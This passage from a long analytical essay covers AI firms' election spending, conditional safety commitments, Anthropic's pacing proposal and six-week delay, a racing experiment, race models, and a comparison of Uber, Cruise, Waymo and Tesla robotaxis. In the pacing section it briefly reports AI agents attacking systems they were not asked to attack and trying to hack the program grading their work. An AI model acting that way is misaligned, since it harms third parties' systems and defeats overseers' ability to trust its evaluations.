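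White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, won 84 of 92 races, or 91 percent. In 74 of those wins, the candidate was already clearly or probably ahead. In the 18 competitive races, where money could have made a difference, Fairshake's candidates won 10, or 56 percent. About half of the group's $154.5 million in spending went to candidates who lost.

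Leading the Future followed a similar plan in the autumn. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told him the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

The two networks entered too few competitive races for a useful comparison. The results below come from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

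| Race | AI spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's groups: $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
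| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |

Public First got the result it wanted in two of its three races, and Leading the Future did in neither of its two. But Democrats won four of the five seats, so a strong election for Democrats could explain these results about as well as the groups' influence. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel campaigned for AI regulation and still won.

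The money may still buy influence even if it doesn't change who wins. Lawmakers tend to listen to the people who helped them, and others may fear becoming a target. CNBC notes that Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency, after Fairshake's heavy spending in 2024. Leading the Future has had no comparable success so far, and it had just over $20 million left after the elections. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

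### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic's support for regulation has also drawn attacks from the White House. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to suit one company or industry. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

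The charge has some support. Anthropic already had staff and procedures for the work that SB 53 requires, so the law added little to its costs, while a newcomer that grows large enough to be covered will have to add them. Like other careful companies, Anthropic also has a reason to want rules that bind its rivals. Its gift to Public First and its employees' donations show that it was willing to pay for political influence.

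The laws are poorly suited to keeping out small competitors. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up. Anthropic objected that the fines in an early version of the RAISE Act might hurt smaller companies. The laws also give Anthropic little advantage over its main rivals, OpenAI and Google, which can easily publish safety plans.

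Anthropic's business interests also don't easily explain why people at competing companies agree with it. Employees of Google and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, have given to Public First's main super PAC. OpenAI has begun supporting stronger state rules and compulsory federal reviews of the most capable models, according to Politico. Anthropic's competitors have no reason to help it shut them out. They might want to join it in shutting out smaller companies, but then the charge would apply to the whole frontier industry.

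Anthropic probably believes in the rules and also expects to comply with them more easily than its competitors would. Its public statements don't show how much each motive matters, because either one would lead a company to endorse SB 53. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a rule that makes the public safer but burdens it more than its rivals, and none of the three state laws does both.

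The charge can hurt the company, whether or not it is fair. Anthropic warns investors in its share-offering document that its position on safety could cause "political backlash". But Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing, and the political risks she highlights include possible nationalisation, so the warning alone does not show how worried the company is. The quarrel with the Pentagon is better evidence that hostile officials can damage Anthropic, but the company's lobbying for state laws may have had nothing to do with that quarrel.

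### Voters and the president

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57 percent of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits. In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Politicians who promise to slow AI down or watch it more closely are therefore taking the popular position.

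AI may not decide many votes, however. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. A politician could probably oppose safety rules without losing many votes, and could support them with little risk.

People feel more strongly about data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November, and Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline". Chow reports that anger over these projects helped Democrats in several important races. People who object to a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills or water supply and have no opinion about engineered viruses. This anger could also hurt Anthropic, because it needs data centres as much as its less cautious rivals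 do.

Republicans could also support safety rules without losing their voters. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, refused when the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked the industry's election money while running for the state Senate and won his race in June. That month, Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving politically poisonous. A handful of races is too few to show that this is true in general, but no candidate in these examples clearly lost because they supported safety.

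Trump changed his language on AI much more than his policy during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force on advanced AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

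Public opinion may have pushed him towards the softer language, especially near an election. The security risks of new models may have too, since his government had restricted Fable in June, well before he used the word "hoax". Either way, a company that asks for rules now faces an administration that accepts some dangers are real but still opposes strong laws. That is a somewhat better position than Anthropic's when Sacks attacked it a year earlier.

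### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 safety advocates made the opposite complaint about Anthropic, after Politico published a confidential federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. They called it weaker than the main bill already under discussion. Anthropic's bill would not have required companies that evaluate models to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only after convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

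The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic had opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 and had endorsed SB 53. These positions are compatible if the federal rules are at least as strong as the state laws they replace, but the advocates thought the draft's rules were weaker. The Next Web reported that Anthropic admitted the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

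The draft is evidence against one version of Sacks's charge, since a company trying to burden its rivals would presumably have asked for stricter licensing and easier ways to block a model. It fits another version better, in which Anthropic wants rules it already meets and relief from stricter ones. It might also have been an attempt to write something a Republican Congress would pass.

Anthropic wrote the draft before Democrats won Congress, so a compromise that looked necessary in October may no longer be. The leak also angered the company's natural allies, whose goodwill was one of the few political benefits it had gained from holding back Claude in 2022. A developer that wants binding rules has to offer enough to satisfy those allies without losing the officials who can block a bill, while one that stays out of the argument can wait and comply with whatever passes.

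## Promises to slow down only if rivals do

Until a law binds every developer, a company can promise to be careful on condition that its rivals are too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written such *conditional commitments* into their safety policies. A company that expects to lose ground by being careful alone, rightly or wrongly, thus allows itself to be less careful, and nobody then learns how much ground it would have lost.

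### What the policies say

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was close to an unconditional promise. It sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. Other developers' behavior could affect this promise only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

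The October 2024 version had a wider exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

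Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. Its February 2025 version says that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant company adopts them, and that Google's own adoption "may depend on" what the others do. This makes sense for safeguards against theft, because securing Google's model does little good if a thief can steal an equally dangerous one from a competitor. But unlike OpenAI's framework, Google's sets out no steps for deciding when the condition applies.

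In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development even if its rivals continued. Its revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as publishing regular risk reports, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that the company led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

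The earlier versions required Anthropic to point to a reckless competitor before relaxing its safeguards, whereas the revision requires it to slow down only if it believes it is ahead. Several companies can each believe they are slightly behind, and if all of them had this policy, none would have to delay.

### The September proposal

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. One reason Amodei (2026) gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they weren't asked to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

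Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
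2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a developer worried about losing ground by being cautious would want.

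His competitors answered within hours. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said of the evaluators that "we will do the same", as quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", which Bates (2026) used as the headline of an article. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct, according to Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). Of the three, only Altman promised a specific step, and it was the one that does not require a company to slow down.

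Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that President Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and then called the idea a "sick conspiracy". Three days later, neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position they had just endorsed. Musk had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development but founded xAI that same year, so his endorsement was weak evidence that he would slow down.

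On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The industry had thus agreed within three weeks to four layers of safety controls and audits, including checks by outsiders. But Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast each company develops AI.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A slowdown could leave customers paying the same price for models that improve more slowly.

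Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer, but it lets each one do so independently. Chief executives who publicly endorse one another's plans are somewhere between the two. A conditional commitment adds to their legal risk, because a company might also say "we will slow down if you do" to invite its rivals to form a cartel.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

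The suit gives companies a real reason to avoid agreeing on a pace, though those that never wanted to slow down can also use it as an excuse. It does not stop any company from slowing down on its own.

### What the companies have slowed

In October, Anthropic seemed to rule out slowing down on its own. According to Mowshowitz, the company promised outside evaluators in its share-offering document but treated the rest of the pacing plan as worthwhile only if the whole industry takes part.

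A month later, Anthropic went further and postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model from November by at least six weeks, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January, Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.

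Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The extra 46 to 76 days are an unusually exact measure of the caution that Amodei wants but Anthropic will not adopt alone.

The cost of the postponement is still unknown. Anthropic kept selling its current products, and it can use computers that are not training a new model to serve paying customers, so its revenue may even rise at first. It could lose sales later if the next model comes out six weeks late. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in nearly $8 billion in six weeks, so if the new model would have raised revenue by 5 to 20 percent, the delay would reduce sales by about $400 million to $1.6 billion.

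Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. They had fallen below their offer price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery unrelated to the news. Still, the shares should have fallen if investors had expected Anthropic to lose its lead because of the six weeks.

OpenAI's main delay came before the essay, in August, when it held back Astra to strengthen its security. In September it also announced that it would not list its shares in 2026. According to Huxiu, Altman said a listing would be unwise while safety work was unfinished. But the same article cites an estimate that OpenAI's second-quarter operating loss was about as large as its revenue, which is a good commercial reason to wait. Postponing a listing slows research only by limiting the money available for it.

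By 1 December, no competitor had visibly matched Anthropic's delay. Gangwar (2026) was still asking in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would slow down.

### An experiment with 338 players

Executives rarely explain how a rival's behavior affects their own, so researchers in Brussels and Middlesbrough ran a small race in which they could record every choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that they recruited 471 people online and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and about 44 percent were South African and 11 percent Polish.

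Each player ran an imaginary company racing one competitor. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned a small payment each round.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who chose the unsafe option half the time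 faced a 30 percent risk.

The large prize made the unsafe choice tempting in every group. Against a rival who always played safe, a player who made just one unsafe move in a nine-round race could win all 100 units instead of splitting them. Even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, that move carried only a 10 percent risk.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices from the second round on |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
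| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. Players in the 10 percent group, which was added later, chose the unsafe option significantly more often. A separate test of players' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. If that move was unsafe, the odds that the player's next move would also be unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 to 70 percent. The effect was weaker in the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, and it narrowly missed statistical significance there.

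Being behind had a smaller and less certain effect, despite the paper's title. If both players had just chosen safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn an even chance into 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and in only one version of the analysis. For players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was a decrease. At most, being one step further behind mattered about as much as the difference between a 10 percent and a 60 percent maximum risk, and the rival's last move mattered about twice as much as either.

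The players' copying resembles Google's conduct after ChatGPT came out, and also OpenAI's clause that lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival has released something dangerous. Copying can also spread caution, since players were more likely to switch to safe play after a rival had played safe.

The size of these effects does not carry over to companies. The players risked a few pounds, had no customers or regulators, and saw each other's choices immediately. The loser of the race got almost nothing, whereas Google still made large profits after losing the lead in chatbots. A setback harmed only the winner, while a dangerous AI system could harm people who had no part in the race. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played without one. It supports the narrower claim that people take more risks when they see a competitor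 taking them.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Economists have tried to separate competitive pressure from a company's other reasons for speed. The most detailed attempt is Gan's model of three racing companies. In the model, each company hurries because it prefers to earn money sooner, wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, and counts only its own share of the harm that its speed adds for all three.

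The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, a total that grows each month. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which is what Gan assumes for companies racing at full speed. Let *V* be the fall in this total if development takes one month longer. In simplified notation, racing companies settle on the speed at which

*V* = *N*(*r* + *k*),

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly value of earning money sooner, and *k* is the monthly value of better odds in the contest. *N* multiplies both because each of three companies counts only a third of the hazard. A delay therefore has to save three times as much before a company thinks it worthwhile.

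In the model *r* is 0.25 percent a month and *k* works out at about 2.5 percent.

| Situation | Formula | How much hazard a month of delay must save |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | *N*(*r* + *k*) | 8.3% |
| No contest, but each counts only its own share of the harm | *Nr* | 0.75% |
| Contest, but each counts all of the harm | *r* + *k* | About 2.8% |
| Common rule for all companies | *r* | 0.25% |

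Racing companies therefore reject a delay that would save 8 percent. If all three delayed one more month at that point, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. Under a common rule, they would keep slowing down until another month saved only a quarter of one percent.

The table also shows why the contest's share of the pressure can't be given as a single figure, since it depends on which factor is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the hurdle from 8.3 percent to 0.75 percent. If the companies already counted all of the harm, removing the contest would lower it only from 2.8 percent to 0.25 percent. Gan also calculates how much of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule each factor explains. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the difference if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent,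 and 44 percent if it is 25 percent.

These results depend on the value of *k*, which Gan inferred from an assumed racing speed. The model therefore can't distinguish a company that will lose its market from one that wrongly expects to.

The model also suggests that the White House accord will not slow companies down, because each still gains just as much from moving fast. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while a common rule on research would cut it to 4.1 percent. Publishing every research finding immediately would work as well as the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. But real companies keep secrets, and published findings would also reach foreign competitors.

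Gan summarises two other models from 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Joint restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their capabilities.

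A conditional promise relies on each side noticing when the other breaks it. If a company can see a rival speed up, it can respond at once, so the rival gains little by cheating. But a rival that can train a stronger model in secret may be months ahead before anyone responds, and even an honest company may speed up in case others already have. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so outsiders can be unaware of a large advance for months. Amodei's evaluators could reduce this problem, but only if they are allowed to tell a company's rivals whether it is keeping to an agreed pace.

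### Excuse or real constraint

Critics object that a conditional promise lets a company take credit for caution without practising it, because some competitor will nearly always be less careful and the company itself decides whether the condition applies. The condition can also benefit the company that sets it, since a common limit on speed helps to protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to regulate its speed.

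Anthropic's recent conduct supports part of the objection. In October it held that slowing down made sense only if the whole industry did so, but in November it slowed down alone. At least for a six-week delay, its belief that slowing down alone would be too damaging was either wrong or never as firm as it sounded. Its conduct also fits its February policy, under which it should delay when it is in the lead. On either reading, a company has no excuse for treating every delay as too damaging.

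Defenders reply that restraint by one firm mostly changes who leads. If Anthropic stops for a year and OpenAI does not, the world gets the same dangerous models a little later, from a company that Anthropic considers less careful. Amodei adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can do more to move others towards good practice. CA23, a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic's strategy, concedes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy.

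The reply is strongest for long pauses. Gan finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, but still has some effect because rivals partly slow down too. Amodei admits that a company can set an example without being the leader, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further than Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluding that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead pushes others to race harder, which is a bad trade-off if its own safety standards are still far too low.

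The plan to lead now and slow down later also depends on having a long enough lead. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will be less than a month ahead when it has built the most capable AI that it thinks it can control. If so, a company that refuses to fall behind could spend only a few weeks on extra safety work, far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

A condition is easier to believe if the company says in advance what would trigger it, lets outsiders check, and does what it can alone in the meantime. OpenAI's clause names a trigger and requires a public announcement, but OpenAI still judges whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Google's clause doesn't name a trigger or require an announcement. Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators and accepted a short delay, but its promise to slow down when it leads depends on its own view of who is ahead. Anthropic will face a test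 of that promise in January, when it has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough and its competitors may have used the six weeks to catch up.

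## Driverless cars: Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla

Anthropic's delay lasted only six weeks. Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla all set out to run robotaxis, taxis that drive themselves, but some tested for years longer than others before they removed the human driver. Enough time has passed to see what happened to each company.

| Company | Road tests with a person in the car | Driverless rides for the public | Spending | Outcome |
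|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | From 2016 | Never | $457 million in 2018, including some other projects | Sold the unit in December 2020 |
| Cruise | About five years | From 2022 | Over $10 billion | General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024 |
| Waymo | About eight years | From 2020 | Billions of dollars a year | Largest American robotaxi service |
| Tesla | About seven months of taxi rides, after years of selling driver assistance | From 2026 | Not reported separately | Much smaller than Waymo but growing fast |

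### Uber

Uber hurried because Travis Kalanick, its chief executive until 2017, thought a competitor with cheap driverless taxis could destroy the company. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the state permit that other companies had obtained. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cancelled the cars' registrations within a week, and Uber took them to Arizona, where the rules were looser.

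On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator was watching a television show on her phone. The New York Times reported that month that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo averaged about 5,600 in California.

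After the fatal crash, Arizona suspended Uber's self-driving tests, and the company kept its self-driving cars off public roads everywhere for nine months. Investors still put $1 billion into its self-driving unit in April 2019. Uber gave up the unit in December 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand for rides and the company needed to cut costs, so the death explains only part of the outcome.

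Uber has so far avoided the loss Kalanick feared, even without the self-driving cars it took risks to develop. It made its first annual operating profit in 2023, three years after selling its self-driving unit, and in 2025 it began offering rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta.

### Cruise

General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. In June 2022 Cruise got permission to charge passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco, 14 months before Waymo did. It then prepared to enter several other cities and aimed for $1 billion in revenue in 2025. San Francisco officials complained that robotaxis were blocking traffic and fire engines. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its San Francisco fleet.

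On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff knew this when they met officials the next day, but they played a video and did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The firm also blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

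The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that its cars were dangerous and that the company had given a misleading account. Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

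Cruise was losing a lot of money before the collision, so General Motors might have closed it anyway. But the suspension helped create the competition that General Motors complained about. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Cruise carried no driverless passengers for most of that time.

The suspension came 22 days after the collision, whereas Florida sued OpenAI 25 months after the launch of GPT-4o. A fast suspension helps careful rivals more than a fine does, because it takes the hasty company's product off the market while customers are still choosing.

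### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It ran cars without drivers in a Phoenix suburb in 2017 and offered driverless rides to the general public there in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund.

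Waymo still launches in each city in stages. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes trials on closed courses followed by phased testing on public roads. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa only in October 2026, after carrying hundreds of thousands of riders there earlier in the year, according to its *From the road* (2026).

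Waymo lost ground because of its caution. Cruise sold driverless rides in San Francisco for more than a year before Waymo could. But as in the business market for AI, the early customers were a tiny part of the later market. Waymo alone now provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Robotaxi companies also find it harder to lock in a lead than chatbot companies do. They need cars, depots and local permission in every new city, so none can win 100 million users in a few months as ChatGPT did. Riders can keep two apps and choose whichever car is closer. This may explain why Alphabet, which owns Google and Waymo, lost a lasting lead when it held back a chatbot but not when it tested its cars for longer.

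### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance.

The human figure comes from police crash records for passenger cars in the same areas. Waymo adjusts it to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous. It also raises the figure to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes thought to go unreported. Without this second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

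Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and lets other researchers download the data. IIHS independently checked Waymo's earlier record, although it had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. After excluding duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report, IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The two analyses differ much more in their results for individual cities.

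| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: all crashes worth reporting to police, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| Total | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The IIHS column includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. This may make robotaxis look worse, because a light bump can break their expensive sensors and so count as a reportable crash. The Austin figure is based on a small sample. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also cautioned Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so results from older miles may not apply to the current system.

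### Freeways and recalls

The human figures in Waymo's analysis exclude freeways, where the company has had the most trouble. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of tests. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and in June recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

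On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults.

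Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. On 20 November it announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

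Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided in the recent construction-zone incidents. But the company, though careful, had put cars back on freeways before solving a problem it knew about. The failure occurred despite years of testing and happened again after the first round of corrections.

The DMV treated Waymo much more leniently than Cruise. It barred Waymo from freeways instead of suspending its whole permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo could still serve the rest of San Francisco and Los Angeles. Only five of its 13 operating areas had freeway rides (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

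The earlier pause did no lasting harm to Waymo's business. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that California ridership was sluggish over the summer, when freeway rides were suspended or only partly restored. The pause may have caused some of that sluggishness. In September, ridership reached a record of 1,528,823 driverless rides, about 357,000 a week.

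### Tesla

In 2015 Tesla began selling Autopilot, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, and a year later it started taking money for a package called Full Self-Driving. Elon Musk, its chief executive, predicted in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Federal regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot seemed to have played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings.

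Tesla kept selling both products. It needed no robotaxi permit because a human was in charge, and after a crash it could blame the driver for not paying attention. IIHS points out that people find supervising such systems tiring and often trust them too much, so some of this inattention is predictable. A Florida jury did hold Tesla partly responsible for a death and awarded $243 million, but only in August 2025, six years after the crash.

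Selling driver assistance early gave Tesla revenue and a vast amount of driving data, but not the lead in robotaxis. Tesla started taxi rides in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). It began removing the supervisors in Austin in January 2026 and announced its first million unsupervised miles in September (Dow 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). At the rate Waymo uses, human drivers would have about four injury crashes over that distance, so a million miles is too few to show whether a system is safer than people.

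| Late 2026 | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Rides a week | Over 500,000 | |
| Cities or metropolitan areas | 13 to 15, depending on the count | 8 |
| Cars | 4,488 | Over 1,300 |
| Driverless miles a week | 3.9 million (average for April to June) | 558,000 (best week by late October) |
| Total miles | 271.3 million by the end of June | 10 million by 2 December, perhaps including supervised miles |

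The weekly mileage figures come from *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), and Tesla's city count comes from *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (闫, 2026). Waymo drives about seven times as far each week as Tesla. But in Austin, Tesla covered 438,000 driverless miles in the week to 18 October, more than Waymo's spring average of 406,000 there. Lambert notes that this compares Tesla's best week with a Waymo figure several months old.

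Tesla is growing faster than Waymo did at the same stage. Waymo took ten years to log its first 10 million self-driving miles, including tests with a person at the wheel. Tesla had access to better computers and AI methods than Waymo had in 2009, which is the latecomer's advantage that Askell and colleagues describe. If Tesla catches up after much less testing and without a serious crash, Waymo's caution will look like a bigger disadvantage than it does now.

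### Who paid for the wait

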